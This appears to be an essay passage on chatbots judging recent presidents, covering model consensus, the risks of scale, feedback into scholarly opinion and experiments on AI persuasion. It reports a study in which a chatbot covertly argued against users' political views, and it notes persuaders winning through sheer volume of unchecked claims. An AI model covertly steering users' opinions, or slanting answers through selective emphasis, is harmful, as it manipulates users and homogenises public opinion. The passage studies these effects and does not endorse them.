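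The MRC has an obvious stake, but OpenAI's reply makes it hard to dismiss the report as invented. The answer also seems bad on its merits. A model could easily use figures and dates to support a statement that many political scientists think Trump has weakened US democracy. But no expert survey provides a scale for ranking him against Hitler, who abolished elections and murdered millions. The "constrained" clause makes the answer worse, because it is a guess about what Trump would have done in a country with weaker courts. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in an election two months later.

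A ranking can be unwelcome without being factually wrong. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from AI companies after chatbots ranked recent presidents on their commitment to fighting antisemitism and put Trump low. His office called the result "contrary to objective historical facts". But such a ranking is a judgement that depends on how much weight someone gives to speeches, appointments and policy towards Israel. If the chatbots made a mistake, it was to give a ranking without explaining the weights.

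### When several models agree

People often check one chatbot by asking another. In December 2025 the columnist Colby Hall had ChatGPT, Grok and Claude analyze a post by Trump, and all three described it as the work of a grandiose man who felt threatened by criticism. In a passage quoted by Political Wire (2025), Hall found their agreement remarkable given their "different architectures, training data, and corporate origins".

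The training data probably differ less than he supposed. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left despite its marketing because it learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models' neutral points shift in similar ways between languages. The average shift of the other ten models predicted a model's own shift with a correlation of 0.61. The shared translated prompts may explain part of this similarity, but the models came from nine developers in five countries.

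In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models from eight laboratories place parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales such as economic policy and the role of religion. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would be a good result for an expert panel, but Gara argues that it shows only that the result is repeatable, because models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake that comparing them would not reveal. He suspects that the shared source for this region is English-language media.

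Nine models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, according to the formula for correlated opinions. The 0.5 is only a guess, and the true figure surely varies by subject. It may well be higher for recent events, since the models all rely on the same few early reports.

Disagreement among models can be more informative. When Gara asked his panel of models how far each party supported the state's basic order, they split most sharply over parties that had just overthrown a government. The models agreed on the facts, but some took "basic order" to mean the old regime and others the new one. More evidence would not have resolved this disagreement, and a user would benefit from knowing that the question was ambiguous.

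Gara also had one model rescore the same parties from cited documents instead of from memory. This changed the placements more than switching to a different model did. It was an early pilot, but it suggests that someone who doubts a chatbot's account of Biden and inflation will learn more by giving it the economists' papers than by asking a second chatbot.

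## Whether an AI's reach calls for more reserve

A popular chatbot that misjudges Biden may give much the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a columnist who misjudges him misleads some readers, and other columnists make different mistakes. Some people conclude that a model should be more reserved about recent leaders than a columnist or a history professor, even if its judgement is just as good as theirs.

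### The argument from scale

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different history teacher whether a relief law worked, and each teacher has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 300 people will get a wrong answer, and there is practically no chance that more than half of the 1,000 will. If they all ask one model that also has a 30% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 30% chance that all of them will get a wrong answer and a 70% chance that none will.

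The average number of misled people is 300 in both cases, so each user is no worse off asking the model. But whether mistakes are shared or independent matters for decisions people make together, such as elections, because independent mistakes partly cancel out and shared ones don't. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice, since two friends who compare answers will find that they match.

Even a small influence adds up. If ten million people ask an AI about a president and the answer changes one mind in a hundred, 100,000 people change their minds, probably in the same direction.

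A reasonable verdict can do harm too, if it makes opinion more uniform. If a chatbot had given every American the prevailing view of Reconstruction in 1948, fewer people would probably have been curious about Du Bois's defense of Reconstruction. And a model that gives its verdict early may influence the scholars whose consensus it is supposed to wait for.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason well without making their views more alike. But they add that Claude may still share its views and say that some claims are false, so they treat scale as a reason to answer carefully rather than stay silent.

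They also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Their example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise also suits the Biden question. Those 1,000 users would include students, loyal Democrats, angry Republicans and people who just want a yes or no.

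Another passage warns that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations". It concerns Claude acting on its own initiative, for example by reporting a suspected fraud to the authorities. A mistaken opinion of a president is usually much easier to take back than a mistaken fraud report, so the warning applies only weakly to verdicts.

It isn't clear that chatbots make opinion more uniform. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to mirror users' biases. If so, a supporter and a critic of Biden may each become more certain of their views and move further apart. The obvious remedy is to give both the same assessment, but people who worry about uniformity want to avoid that.

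### How answers could shape the later consensus

The waiting view and the early-expert view both treat the scholars' verdict as something independent of the model. That stops being true if models' answers influence the scholars. The feedback would have six steps:

| Step | What we know |
|---|---|
| A model describes a president to its users | Happens every day |
| The description changes some users' opinions | Observed in experiments on other topics, usually as a small effect |
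| People publish text that models wrote | Observed for social media posts and an encyclopedia |
| Scholars absorb some of it and judge the president differently | Conjecture |
| Developers train new models on what the scholars write | Very likely, though nobody has traced a verdict this far |
| The new models cite the scholars as independent confirmation | Conjecture |

Grokipedia, which Grok writes, is the clearest example of the third step. Its articles cite fewer sources than Wikipedia's, according to a study described in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026). That makes feedback harder to detect, because a reader who can't trace a claim can't tell whether it started with a model. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*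 (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Scholars who rank presidents read archives and one another's books, and nobody has shown that a chatbot changed how they ranked any president. The organizers of the next survey could start to test this by asking respondents whether they had consulted a chatbot.

A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a slant in models' answers moves Biden's rank among scholars by *t* places, and each later round of models and scholars passes on a fraction *g* of the previous shift. The total shift is:

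*t* + *gt* + *g*²*t* + … = *t* / (1 − *g*)

If *t* is 2 places, the total is 2.5 places when *g* is 0.2, 4 places when *g* is 0.5, and 20 places when *g* is 0.9. Nobody has measured *g*. It is probably small today because scholars have many other sources, but it would grow if they relied on models for most of their reading.

### Experiments on influence

The experiment closest to the Biden question used accounts of history. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote with no political instructions, with a liberal framing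 or with a conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
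| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The third row matters most here because GPT-4o's readers ended up slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's, even though nobody had asked the model to take a side. A model can therefore influence opinion through its choice of facts and wording alone.

The effect was small, and the researchers couldn't detect it when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. They tested only two events and one model, which is now old. The comparison with Wikipedia also can't show which text was closer to neutral, since Wikipedia's summaries may themselves have been slanted.

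Models have much more influence when someone tells them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

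The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

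Among participants who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results suggest that a long answer full of facts can persuade people whether or not the facts are right. They don't measure how far a model moves people when it simply answers a question, because the researchers had told the AI to change minds. Persuasiveness may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

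In ordinary use, a chatbot gets few chances to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

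The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. On a broader three-question measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open one was 0.36.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't fully explain why it was small. Another reason may be that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

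This is reassuring about hidden slants in conversations on other subjects, but less so about verdicts. A user who asks about Biden has already raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer, as participants did in the open conversation. Still, 21 points is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary verdict, because that chatbot was deliberately arguing against the user.

A smaller test in the same study, run before the main experiment, comes closer. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favorable view and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open argument, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer on a subject the user brings up can therefore noticeably shift their opinion for at least three weeks.

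AlphaGalileo's press release on the history experiment, *AI's hidden bias*, warns that such effects "could compound" for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their weekly surveys, but their participants received so few covert arguments that the question remains open.

### Silence has the same reach

Scale makes every kind of mistake more serious, so it can't by itself favor silence or balance over a verdict. A model that refuses to discuss a president, or gives his critics too little space, does so with millions of people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. The history experiment shows that an answer without a verdict can still move opinion.

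People who favor verdicts add that a stated verdict is easier to check than an unexplained selection of facts. If a model calls Biden slightly above average because of his legislation, a user can dispute either the legislation or its importance. But a user may never notice that a smooth summary leaves out the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Askell and colleagues count "selective emphasis" as a form of deception if it is meant to create a false impression, though most slanted summaries probably aren't written with that aim.

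This reply is right about what users can check, but it overestimates how often they do so. Hackenburg's participants rarely spotted false claims. In the basic income study, people could easily tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it shifted their views about ten times as much as the covert one did. A model that gives a verdict also has to select facts to support it, so both the verdict and the choice of facts influence users.

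Stating a verdict openly treats users more fairly, because they know they are being offered a conclusion and can reject it. It also lets other people check the AI's judgment. A journalist can put the same question to a chatbot a hundred times, publish its verdicts and ask historians what is wrong with them. Nobody can correct a thousand history teachers at once, but if the developer fixes a mistake in the chatbot, every later user benefits.

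### Ways to answer with less influence

Labeling an answer as AI-generated is probably not enough. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels.

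Three other approaches fall between silence and a free hand, and a developer could combine them:

| Approach | Repeated errors | Uniform opinion | Feedback to later consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only on request | Fewer people receive a wrong verdict | Helps somewhat | Helps little, because summaries still spread |
| Reasons before the verdict | Users can catch some errors | Helps if users weigh the reasons for themselves | Helps if writers cite the original evidence |
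| Dated verdicts with open revisions | Later users get the correction | Helps little | Helps most, because scholars can identify the model's verdicts |

Giving verdicts only on request is the easiest option to adopt, since Anthropic already wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. It would probably keep verdicts rare. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics makes up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, and only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. That is about 150 conversations in a million. Anthropic reports that a much higher share, 5.75%, touch on politics, but it also counts conversations about public policy and social issues. The number with verdicts may be higher than 150 in a million, because an answer that the analysis classed as an explanation could easily contain one.

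Under this rule, a model wouldn't give a verdict on Biden's presidency to a student who asked only for a summary, but the summary could still be slanted. A developer would need to test ordinary summaries as carefully as opinions.

Putting the reasons first gives users a chance to reach their own conclusion before they see the model's. None of these experiments tested whether the order matters, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The number of reasons may matter more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. A model should therefore give the two or three facts that its verdict most depends on, with their sources, and the best reason to disagree. Hardly anyone would check twenty supporting facts, even though a list that long would look more thorough.

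Dating verdicts is the best way to deal with feedback. If a model writes "as of December 2026" and names the evidence it used, a historian who finds the passage in 2040 can see that it was written before Biden's papers opened. Developers could also keep such passages out of later training data, or at least avoid counting them as scholarly opinion.

A chatbot has no single text to revise openly, but its developer could publish a reference answer to each of the most common questions about recent leaders and record every change with its date and reason. Such a record could have shown whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's answer comparing Trump with Hitler. The record wouldn't reach people who had read the old answer and never asked again. The model could tell returning users that its assessment had changed, but only if it stored their earlier political questions, and many users would reasonably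 refuse to allow that.
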